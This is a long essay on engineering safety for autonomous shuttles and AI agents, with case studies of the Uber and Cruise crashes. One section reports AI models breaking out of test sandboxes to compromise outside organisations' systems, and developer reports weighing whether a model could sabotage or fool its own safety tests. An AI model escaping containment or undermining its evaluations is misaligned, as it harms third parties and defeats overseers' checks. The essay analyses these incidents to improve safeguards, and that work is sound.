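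Nobody knows which kind of agent they have, but a general-purpose one has more opportunities for rare faults because people use it for so many things. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that as models improve, developers will see fewer minor failures and may remove the outside checks.

Some of their argument is out of date. In 2025 they described language models as having no explicit model of the world and expected them to fail often. Since then, Claude has written machine-checked proofs about 123 software libraries. But that work supports their main recommendation, because the proof checker meant that no one had to trust Claude.

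Few tasks have such a good checker. A business strategy has none, and even a simple request can depend on facts unavailable to a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an agent rewriting a text. The guard may be unable to determine whether the user is a non-native speaker who wants help with grammar or a student plagiarizing.

A company can sometimes undo a mistake it couldn't prevent, so actions that can't be undone need the strictest limits. A shuttle company, for example, can restore yesterday's map, but it can't retract a passenger's address once a stranger has seen it.

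For agents, the dependability approach should come first because it works even when the model is wrong. A guard can, for example, keep passenger records out of an email to a tyre supplier, but whether the email is honest still depends largely on the model.

### Lessons for developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take. Bloomfield and Rushby criticised these frameworks at a November 2024 conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). None of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weaker evidence, such as *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and on adjusting the model afterwards.

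The developers' commitments also focused on catastrophes that malicious users might cause. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted them to cover ordinary failures too, because a minor risk can become intolerable at scale. If an agent sends one email in 100,000 to the wrong person, a small firm may never notice, but across 100 million emails a day the same error rate would send 1,000 to the wrong person.

Their most practical suggestion is to complete the whole process, including the hazard analysis, for some representative uses. A developer could do this for an agent that edits business records, and the shuttle's company could then build on that analysis. The analysis should also cover the service around the model. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024, and a model's developer can distribute a bad update just as widely.

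They would also have developers assess the decision to release a model as well as the model itself. This assessment would cover how much harm could occur before anyone noticed that the decision was wrong, and whether the company could reverse it. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, but once it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

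### Can anyone specify what an agent should do?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam imagined hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use, and complained that many people who worry about AI catastrophes had rejected such practices entirely.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes explains why this is difficult. Byrnes researches AI safety and previously worked at an engineering firm that built part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The part worked, although nobody could test it there beforehand.

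In Byrnes's account, engineers assure safety by knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters, knowing the conditions it will face, and understanding its parts well enough to predict how the whole will perform. They take many measurements during testing and compare them with those predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something they overlooked.

Byrnes considers *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could found and run a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI system that could invent one would be valuable because it could do work that nobody could specify in advance.

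Byrnes doesn't think a list of prohibitions solves the problem, although it would be shorter. A system that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes. If it reliably follows the spirit, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit.

Byrnes still sees a need for high-reliability engineering. Powerful AI systems will have to work the first time they act freely in the world, and Byrnes knows of no other way to achieve that. The specification might have to describe a system's motives instead of its actions, but nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification.

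One reader replied that developers could still make AI 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail in cold rain. Another reader suggested borrowing from STPA and specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, engineers keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

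The STPA reply works well for the map agent. The unwanted outcome is a shuttle driving into a trench, and one way this can happen is if the agent has permission to reopen roads. The engineers can remove that permission without listing everything else the agent might do.

Withholding access works much less well for an agent that runs a company, because the job requires money, accounts and contact with strangers. So Achiam's advice suits agents whose owners can withhold most kinds of access, and Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as owners grant more access. Even then, a developer can adopt some practices from other industries without a full specification, such as deciding in advance who may stop a release.

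### What the developers' risk reports claim

Anthropic has begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concerns its model Claude Opus 4.6 and the danger that a model might misuse its access to undermine people's work. The argument includes three claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, give little reason to expect such behaviour.
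2. Anthropic's tests found no dangerous, consistent goals of the model's own, although it misbehaved in some limited contexts.
3. The model could not have undermined those tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage under similar headings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, adds evidence from monitoring the model's training and examines abilities that would make sabotage easier, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without showing it.

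The second claim depends on the third, because a model that could fool the tests would make the second claim unreliable. One of Anthropic's reasons for believing the third claim was that Opus 4.6 had limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason gets weaker as models improve, whereas evidence about the shuttle's brakes stays valid until someone changes the brakes.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Anthropic also had no plans to release a stronger internal model.

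It is a good sign that the company changed its conclusion in response to events, but "low" is hard to check. The shuttle's reviewers can compare test results with the figure of one death in ten million hours. No similar comparison could show whether "low" was correct or whether the risk was acceptable.

Monitoring models in use also provides evidence about their safety. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. Unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and they were aimed at finishing the user's task. This low rate would still allow up to 100 such actions per million outputs.

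### The test environments that failed

Developers test dangerous abilities in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

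Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this isn't a useful failure rate because the risk depended on how many runs had an internet connection. A properly closed environment would have prevented all three incidents.

Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that the two companies' incidents differed in severity and that the attacks at first went unnoticed. Both companies were testing the models with relaxed restrictions, as Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the released products would hack other companies.

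They do show that a test environment needs its own safety case. Anthropic's environment had no equivalent of the self-test that keeps the shuttle stopped when a door is open. Before each run, a program could try to reach the internet and cancel the test if it succeeded. This check wouldn't catch a boundary that failed later, as OpenAI's did, so a separate monitor should also watch for outside connections and stop the run if it detects one.

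Similar problems occurred outside the developers' own tests. In cybersecurity tests that month, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 actions by which models tried to compromise real people or organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell which was more likely to take such actions.

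The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments, and that OpenAI delayed a release while it worked on its security. Shared standards would suit this problem well because a developer can list the connections that a closed environment must not have, even though it can't list everything a model might do in a test.

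The newer Mythos 5.1 also got outside a sandbox during external testing, when a partner saw it read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Reading files usually does less harm than breaking into another organisation, but a developer can't rely on the model alone to stay within its limits.

### The European response

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess the harm these could do and take steps to limit it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, just after the incidents came to light. That month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

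Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and made formal requests. The Commission asked developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't leave. A reviewer of a safety case would ask for much the same evidence.

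On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It may open formal investigations in December or January and could fine each company up to 3% of its annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption is reasonable for a test that stays inside its environment, just as a company shouldn't need road approval to test a shuttle on a closed track. But once an agent gets out of its test environment, the people outside face the same danger whether or not it was being tested. If the exemption covers such cases, the EU should narrow it.

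## Deciding whether a failure was a design fault or emergent behaviour

Suppose the shuttle meets another company's delivery robot on the single-lane stretch. The shuttle is programmed to stop for anything its ODD doesn't list, and the robot is programmed to give way to vehicles, so each stops and waits for the other to move. Ten minutes later, an ambulance arrives behind the shuttle and can't get past, even though every part of both machines has worked as its makers intended.

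This failure was emergent behaviour, because it arose from an interaction that neither company specified, and also a design fault, because the shuttle had no rule about how long to wait. An investigator will learn more by asking three separate questions than by choosing between the two terms.

### Three questions

*Did anyone specify the behaviour?* The engineers specified that each of the two machines should stop, but nobody specified the standoff between them.

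Someone could probably have foreseen the failure with reasonable effort. The shuttle's engineers may never have heard of this robot, but programmers have known for decades about deadlock, in which two programs each wait forever for the other.

A different design could have prevented the failure. After 30 seconds, the shuttle could propose reversing to the last stop and ask the remote operator to confirm. The same rule would work for a broken-down van or a cow, so the designers wouldn't have needed to think of delivery robots.

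The answers differ for other failures. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard for a child and a seat belt bruises a passenger. The engineers specified the braking and could have foreseen the bruise, but gentler braking would have put the child at risk.

Whether the failure was foreseeable depends on how the investigator describes it. If the description specifies the model of robot, the bend and the day, nobody could have foreseen the failure, so a company that wants to avoid blame will prefer that description. Its critics will prefer a broad one, such as "something went wrong on a single lane", which anyone could have foreseen. A fair description is the least detailed one that still suggests a particular precaution. Here, that would be "an obstacle that waits for the shuttle to move first".

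### Software does what its makers built it to do

People who regard failures as design faults usually argue that, because software doesn't wear out, any harm a program does must come from faults in its requirements, code, data or stated limits, which engineers could have corrected.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Among hundreds of such accidents over 40 years, Leveson found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The O'Reilly textbook section *12.2 Safety requirements* mentions an Airbus accident at Warsaw in which the braking software followed its specification, which omitted a rare situation.

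This view is hopeful, because engineers know how to improve requirements, but it is almost impossible to disprove. After any accident, an investigator can write a requirement that would have prevented it and call its absence a defect. "Do not wait more than 30 seconds for a delivery robot" looks obvious in hindsight. Leveson's finding has the same weakness, because an accident is itself a reason to call the requirements incomplete. The finding does show that careful coding doesn't protect against bad requirements, but not that engineers could have written the right ones beforehand.

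Developers can't check every state a complex software system can enter. Leveson cites an estimate that TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, has 10⁴⁰ possible states. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years. A formal proof helps only with properties that someone has thought to state.

The term "design fault" should therefore imply criticism of the designers only if a competent team could have found the defect before the failure.

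### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accidents theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that people don't expect or can't immediately see. It is *tightly coupled* if trouble in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

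The number of possible combinations makes this plausible. A system with 50 parts has 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each group would need about 3,300 hours for the groups of three and 38,000 for the groups of four, or about 20 years of full-time work. Adding backups doesn't necessarily help, because each backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

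*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies the theory to weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. Better testing can make failures rarer but can't eliminate them, so Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person corrected it. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, its operator can stop it after the first mistake. Without that check, it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Many copies could also fail in the same way at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

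This is a good argument for limiting what an autonomous system can do before someone intervenes. It is weaker as an argument that accidents are unforeseeable, because part of it shows only that failures become more likely with more use. A system that fails on average once in a million encounters has an 86% chance of failing at least once in two million. Burst tyres also become more likely the more people drive, and they are foreseeable.

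Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compared Perrow's theory with accident records. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining as loosely coupled, yet it has always been dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, because Perrow's theory concerns unexpected accidents, and many people can die in a mine from rockfalls that everyone expects.

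Leveson and colleagues' other criticism is more serious. Perrow admitted that the ratings might partly reflect how often each industry had such accidents, which would make the theory circular. They also point out that, by his definitions, "system accidents" differ from ordinary ones only in that nobody anticipated the interaction. A company that never looked for dangerous interactions could truthfully say it hadn't anticipated any.

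Calling a failure a "normal accident" can make it easy to forget that parts of it were preventable. One of Scharre's own examples is an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003. Training exercises had already shown that the battery's system for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, and Scharre acknowledges that this part of the failure was preventable.

### Leveson's theory of accidents

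Leveson agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but disagrees that accidents are inevitable in particular industries. In Leveson's STAMP theory, safety is an emergent property because it belongs to the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

Emergent behaviour in this sense can be quite predictable. A traffic jam arises from interactions between cars, and commuters predict it every morning.

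Engineers control safety through *constraints*, which are rules about the states a system may enter. For example, the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage cabinet is open, and the shuttle must never go too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. Accidents happen when no person or component adequately enforces such a constraint. The shuttle's runtime monitor enforces the speed constraint, along with the staff who clear leaves, the manager who decides how much time they get, and the authority that approves the service.

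Each of these controllers needs a correct *process model*, which is its representation of the thing it controls. The monitor's model is wrong if it assumes normal braking on wet leaves, and the manager's is wrong if reports of late stops never arrive.

Control can also weaken gradually. Suppose the manager cuts the leaf inspection from 20 minutes to 15, and later to 10. Nothing happens during a dry month, so the cuts look harmless. Then, on a wet morning, the shuttle detects a branch slightly late and hits it, because wet leaves have lengthened its stopping distance and left no margin for the delay. An investigator who looked only at the late detection would miss the inspection cuts that made it dangerous.

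Constraints can prevent accidents whose causes nobody has imagined. The speed constraint protects against unexpected obstacles, such as a branch or a horse, provided the shuttle can detect them. Leveson and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that concentrates on keeping submarines from flooding. In 45 years, the programme had no loss involving a lack of hull integrity. They warn that other organisations may struggle to copy it, because it covers a narrow set of hazards and the navy has no competitors.

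STAMP has a hindsight problem too. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that nobody enforced, such as "never block an ambulance", even if nobody had thought to write it down. Leveson accepts that engineers face "unknown unknowns" and that simulation covers only what they thought of. STAMP is therefore more useful for finding what to fix than for judging who should have foreseen the failure.

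### Do learned components make failures unforeseeable?

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, compare two ways of controlling a thermostat. Traditional control theory can model it with three parameters, and turning the dial slightly produces a little more heat. A modern neural network has millions of parameters, and they argue that nobody can predict the effect of a small change without having seen that exact change before. A network also works with measurements instead of meanings, so it may confuse a red shirt with an apple because both are patches of red pixels, a mistake few people would expect.

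The legal scholar Ryan Calo expects that useful systems will sometimes surprise everyone involved, and that courts may then need something other than foreseeability to decide who is liable.

Engineers often can't predict a particular error, but they can foresee that errors will happen. If the five shuttles pass 3,600 pedestrians a day and the detector misses one in 100,000, the company should expect about 13 misses a year, although it can't know whom the detector will miss. The company can't call a miss a surprise if it has measured its miss rate, and if it hasn't, it has skipped an obvious step.

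Unpredictability is a better excuse when the learned component fails in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. For example, the detector might learn to use the yellow line along the kerb to find people, and start missing them when the council repaints the line white. The engineers could know that detectors sometimes rely on the background without knowing that this one relies on the line. Whether they should have found out depends on how much testing was reasonable.

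### What counts as foreseeable

In *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020) separate *weak emergence*, in which people could have imagined how the outcome would arise, from *strong emergence*, in which they couldn't. This is close to the foreseeability question, but the distinction is hard to apply. For example, they classify hurricanes that exceed a structure's design limits as strong emergence, although an engineer on a stormy coast can easily imagine one.

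What people imagine also depends on where they live. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Smart and colleagues suggest that its designers may not have considered people sleeping on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. Even if no designer thought of it, a company selling vacuum cleaners in South Korea could easily have learned about floor mats.

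A workable standard is that a hazard was foreseeable if a competent team would probably have found it using published methods and the information available at the time. The effort a team puts into finding hazards should be in proportion to the possible harm, so a shuttle company has to look much harder than a toymaker.

This standard is hard to apply fairly because the investigator already knows what happened. Dobbe (2022) notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that hindsight bias leads people to focus on what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense at the time. The same bias leads to unfair judgments of designers.

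A blind test can help an investigator judge whether a hazard was foreseeable. The investigator gives several teams the design documents from before the accident and asks them to list the hazards, without mentioning the accident. If each team had an even chance of finding the hazard, five independent teams would all miss it only about 3% of the time, so five misses would be fairly strong evidence that it was hard to foresee. If four of the five found it within a week, the company would have little excuse for missing it. The teams may guess why they are being asked, so the investigator should also give them documents from systems that had no accident.

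### Who pays

In American negligence law, fault often means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. If nobody could have foreseen what a company's autonomous shuttle did, the company may not be at fault, and the injured person may have to bear the loss. This gives companies a financial reason to call their systems' failures emergent.

Smart and colleagues would judge companies by something they can control, which is how well they test their systems and explain the limits to each other and to users. They describe four kinds of failure, which on the shuttle could look like this:

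| Kind of failure | On the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Syntactic: the sensors misidentify something | The detector takes a person in grey for a shadow, and its supplier never told the manufacturer that this could happen |
| Semantic: the software doesn't capture what people meant | "Stop for pedestrians" leaves out people on scooters |
| Testing: a necessary test is missing | Nobody tested umbrellas at dusk |
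| Warning: users don't learn about a limit | The manufacturer didn't tell the operator that the detector works poorly in fog |

A court can check test records and emails more easily than it can decide what was foreseeable, and can use them to divide the cost between the supplier, the manufacturer and the operator. But the proposal leaves open how much testing is enough, and warnings in a shuttle's manual do little to protect pedestrians who haven't read it. Smart and colleagues offer the proposal as an addition to *strict liability*, under which a producer pays even if nobody proves fault, and they find the case for strict liability compelling in some contexts.

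The European Union has chosen liability without fault for defective products in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court should presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence.

In the preamble, the European Union says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the same preamble, a company can't escape liability for harm by pointing out that its product was built to be capable of "unexpected behaviour". The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is much harder than proving that its own engineers didn't know about it. This defence doesn't apply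 in member states that have removed it.

Strict liability is better for the injured pedestrian, who shouldn't have to reconstruct how a neural network went wrong. Smart and colleagues' test is more useful afterwards, when the companies argue over how much each should pay.

### Prevention, margins or recovery

The dispute also affects how a company should spend its safety budget. Suppose the shuttle's engineers expect ten injuries over the fleet's lifetime and can afford only one of two programmes. A prevention programme would prevent three-quarters of the injuries with foreseeable causes. A recovery programme, with softer bumpers and a faster way to halt the fleet, would halve injuries from all causes.

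Prevention avoids six of the ten injuries if eight have foreseeable causes, but only three if four do. Recovery avoids five in either case. With these made-up figures, prevention is better when more than two-thirds of the injuries have foreseeable causes.

Margins are useful when engineers can foresee the kind of failure but not its details. Some researchers cite air traffic control and aircraft carriers as evidence that well-run organisations can avoid normal accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems aren't tightly coupled, because their designers built in slack. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. The shuttle's operator could similarly run its vehicles several minutes apart, so that one unexpected stop doesn't immediately affect the next shuttle.

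Recovery matters most for failures that nobody foresees. After a sudden crash in share prices in 2010, American regulators pursued "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly, whatever the reason. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. The shuttle's company could likewise halt all five vehicles if two stop without explanation within an hour.

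### A procedure for the investigator

An investigator could work through the steps below for a serious failure. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025) is a technical guide for the chemical industry.

1. Preserve what people knew. Save the software, training data, ODD, hazard list and safety case as they stood before the failure.
2. Name the broken constraint, and list every machine, person and organisation that should have enforced it. In the standoff, the constraint is that the shuttle must not block an ambulance.
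3. Check each controller against the four conditions that Dobbe takes from Leveson's work. It needs the right goal, the ability to act, information about the current state, and a correct model of what it controls. The shuttle could reverse, but nobody had given it the goal of keeping the lane clear.
4. Find out whether anyone specified the behaviour. Answer separately for each part and for the whole system.
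5. Decide whether a competent team could have foreseen it. Look for near misses, ignored warnings and similar failures at other companies. If there are none, consider a blind test.
6. Decide whether a different design could have prevented it. Describe a specific design that was possible at the time, estimate its cost and check whether it would have created new hazards.
7. Choose the label last. If the failure was foreseeable and preventable at reasonable cost, treat it as a design fault, even if it arose from an interaction. If it was foreseeable but too costly to prevent, find out who accepted the risk and whether the safety case mentions it. If it arose from an interaction that a competent team would probably have missed, "emergent" is a fair description, and the company should look first at its margins and recovery.
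8. Publish the hazard. Once other companies can read about the standoff, they can no longer call it unforeseeable.

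## What investigated failures show

Two self-driving car accidents in the United States left enough evidence to examine whether anyone had specified each cause and whether it was foreseeable and preventable. Larger collections of failures provide numbers but much less detail about each case.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's output from the car's data.

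| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
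| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle, still in the path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car was then traveling at 39 mph, having slowed slightly for a planned right turn.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no goal of "crossing the road" for pedestrians away from a crossing. For more than four seconds she walked steadily towards the car's path while the software predicted that she would stay out of it.

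The braking design then made things worse. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation needing braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the employee took over, without telling the employee. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it slowed down gently and left any further action to the employee.

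When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had acted instantly. With only the pause removed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because braking that built up at 5 m/s³ would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The pause and the slow build-up were each dangerous, and fixing only one would have left most of the problem in place.

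Uber was worried about false alarms and had some reason to be. In the previous 18 months, other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, and needless hard braking would have made such crashes more likely. But a company that weakens automatic braking needs another way to protect pedestrians, and Uber had been removing its other protections.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse, but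 it would very probably have helped.

Uber put two employees in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. The employee in Tempe was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

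| Cause | Did anyone specify it? | Was the danger foreseeable? | Was it preventable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software didn't expect people to cross away from crossings | Yes, by omission | Yes, Uber trained its employees to watch for them | Yes, Uber added this within months |
| It discarded past positions when the class changed | The rule, but not its effect on a person with a bicycle | Probably, with a test of that case | Yes, Uber later kept the positions |
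| It paused and limited its braking | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps with more false stops |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Yes | Yes | Yes, Uber later changed its radar frequency |
| One employee watched the road, with little oversight | Yes | Yes, Uber had caught 18 employees breaking its phone rule | Yes, with a second person and an attention alarm |

The second row is the best candidate for emergent behaviour. The software ignored a woman crossing the road, although nobody had programmed it to, because its changing classifications interacted with a rule about past positions. Even so, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber employees regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. A team that had staged such a crossing with a bicycle would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

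The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That ranking is hard to defend as a guide to prevention because, as the investigators point out, people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Another employee might have watched the road that night, but Uber's design would still have depended on every employee doing so on every trip.

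### Macrae's five sources of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) looked further into the organisation, coding 48 public reports on the crash and grouping the problems under five headings. The reports included investigation files, Uber's own safety reviews and detailed press articles.

| Source of risk | Example from Uber |
|---|---|
| Structural: how parts affect one another | Wrong classifications blocked path prediction, which delayed the response until the braking limits applied |
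| Organisational: how people manage the work | Nobody had the job of managing operational safety |
| Technological: what the machine can and can't do | The car relied on experimental software with simpler protections switched off |
| Epistemic: what people know and fail to learn | Staff reportedly took days to review near misses, including a car that drove on the pavement |
| Cultural: what people value and assume | Managers reportedly focused on the number of miles driven |

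The links between these headings are the most useful part of the analysis. According to press reports that Macrae cites, the wish to drive more miles contributed to the decision to cut the employees in each car from two to one. A new target allowed passengers no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later the company reduced the software's emergency braking. Someone reviewing only the staffing change might have accepted it on the assumption that the emergency braking was unchanged, and someone reviewing only the braking change might have assumed that a second employee was still in the car.

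Leveson would call this a gradual loss of control, and Perrow would call it an interaction between tightly coupled parts. Macrae's evidence fits both theories, so it can't be used to choose between them. Macrae draws 24 patterns of risk from a single accident and calls the result provisional. Some of the patterns rest on anonymous accounts in the press. The study also has no comparison company, so rival developers may have been just as obsessed with mileage but luckier. The pattern headings are still a good checklist for a company looking for gaps in its own hazard analysis.

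### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m) and severely injured her. Cruise describes the first impact as unavoidable and says the software mistook a frontal collision for a side one.

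Pulling over is a normal fallback. After a minor collision, such as a scraped door, clearing the lane protects everyone from a second crash, but if someone is under the car, moving at all is about the worst thing it can do. Cruise's engineers had specified the manoeuvre but not dragging a person, and the software had to classify the collision correctly to tell the two situations apart.

Any careful driver knows that someone may be under the vehicle after a collision, even though hardly anyone would predict that another driver would throw a pedestrian in front of the car. One precaution is to stay still after any impact that might involve a person until someone has checked. This would block more lanes after minor crashes, but that drawback seems small. The car had also detected the pedestrian before it stopped, so its software had a reason to be cautious. By the standard of a competent team,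 omitting this precaution was a design fault.

The public evidence about Cruise's decisions mostly concerns what the company did after the incident. Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped, but not that it had dragged a pedestrian. It tried to show regulators a 45-second video, but only part of it got through because of connection problems, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

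General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's handling of the accident. The firm found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024), but it did find poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and a lack of coordination (Fortune, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, which suggests that the firm's conclusion was too lenient.

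The commentator Luu, who summarised the firm's report, thinks the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, regulators shouldn't rely on companies to volunteer bad news. The operator of a driverless shuttle could agree in advance that the complete recording of any collision will go to the regulator automatically, before managers discuss how to describe it.

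### Ordinary failures under the sea

Fatal accidents are weak evidence of how often things go wrong. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz studied *Sentry*, an underwater research vehicle that typically works alone for 12 to 24 hours. Its crew write a report after every dive, whether or not anything went wrong, so the reports are a much less selective record than news stories.

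| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 57% |
| Something departed from the plan, but the mission succeeded | 168 | 38% |
| The crew or vehicle aborted the mission | 24 | 5% |

Of the 192 dives with a failure, 88% still achieved their main goal, so recovery mattered a great deal, whatever the cause. The figure doesn't transfer directly to a shuttle, because a shuttle that drifts off course beside a pavement may not get the chance to correct itself, as a vehicle in empty water can.

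The evidence about causes is weaker. The researchers used two language models to classify each failure in the reports as caused by hardware, software, the environment or human error. The models' labels matched in only 68% of the 387 cases the researchers compared, and the researchers resolved the disagreements by hand. The researchers concluded that no single cause accounted for a majority of failures, but didn't publish the share for each.

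One dive shows why the models struggled. A methane sensor mounted on the outside of *Sentry* created uneven drag, which made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 m/s. The failure could count as hardware, because of the sensor's shape, as software, because the controller couldn't compensate, or as human error, because someone mounted the sensor there. All three descriptions are true, but the method allows only one. The crew dealt with the problem by limiting later dives to 0.6 m/s, without settling on a category.

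### Incidents at work

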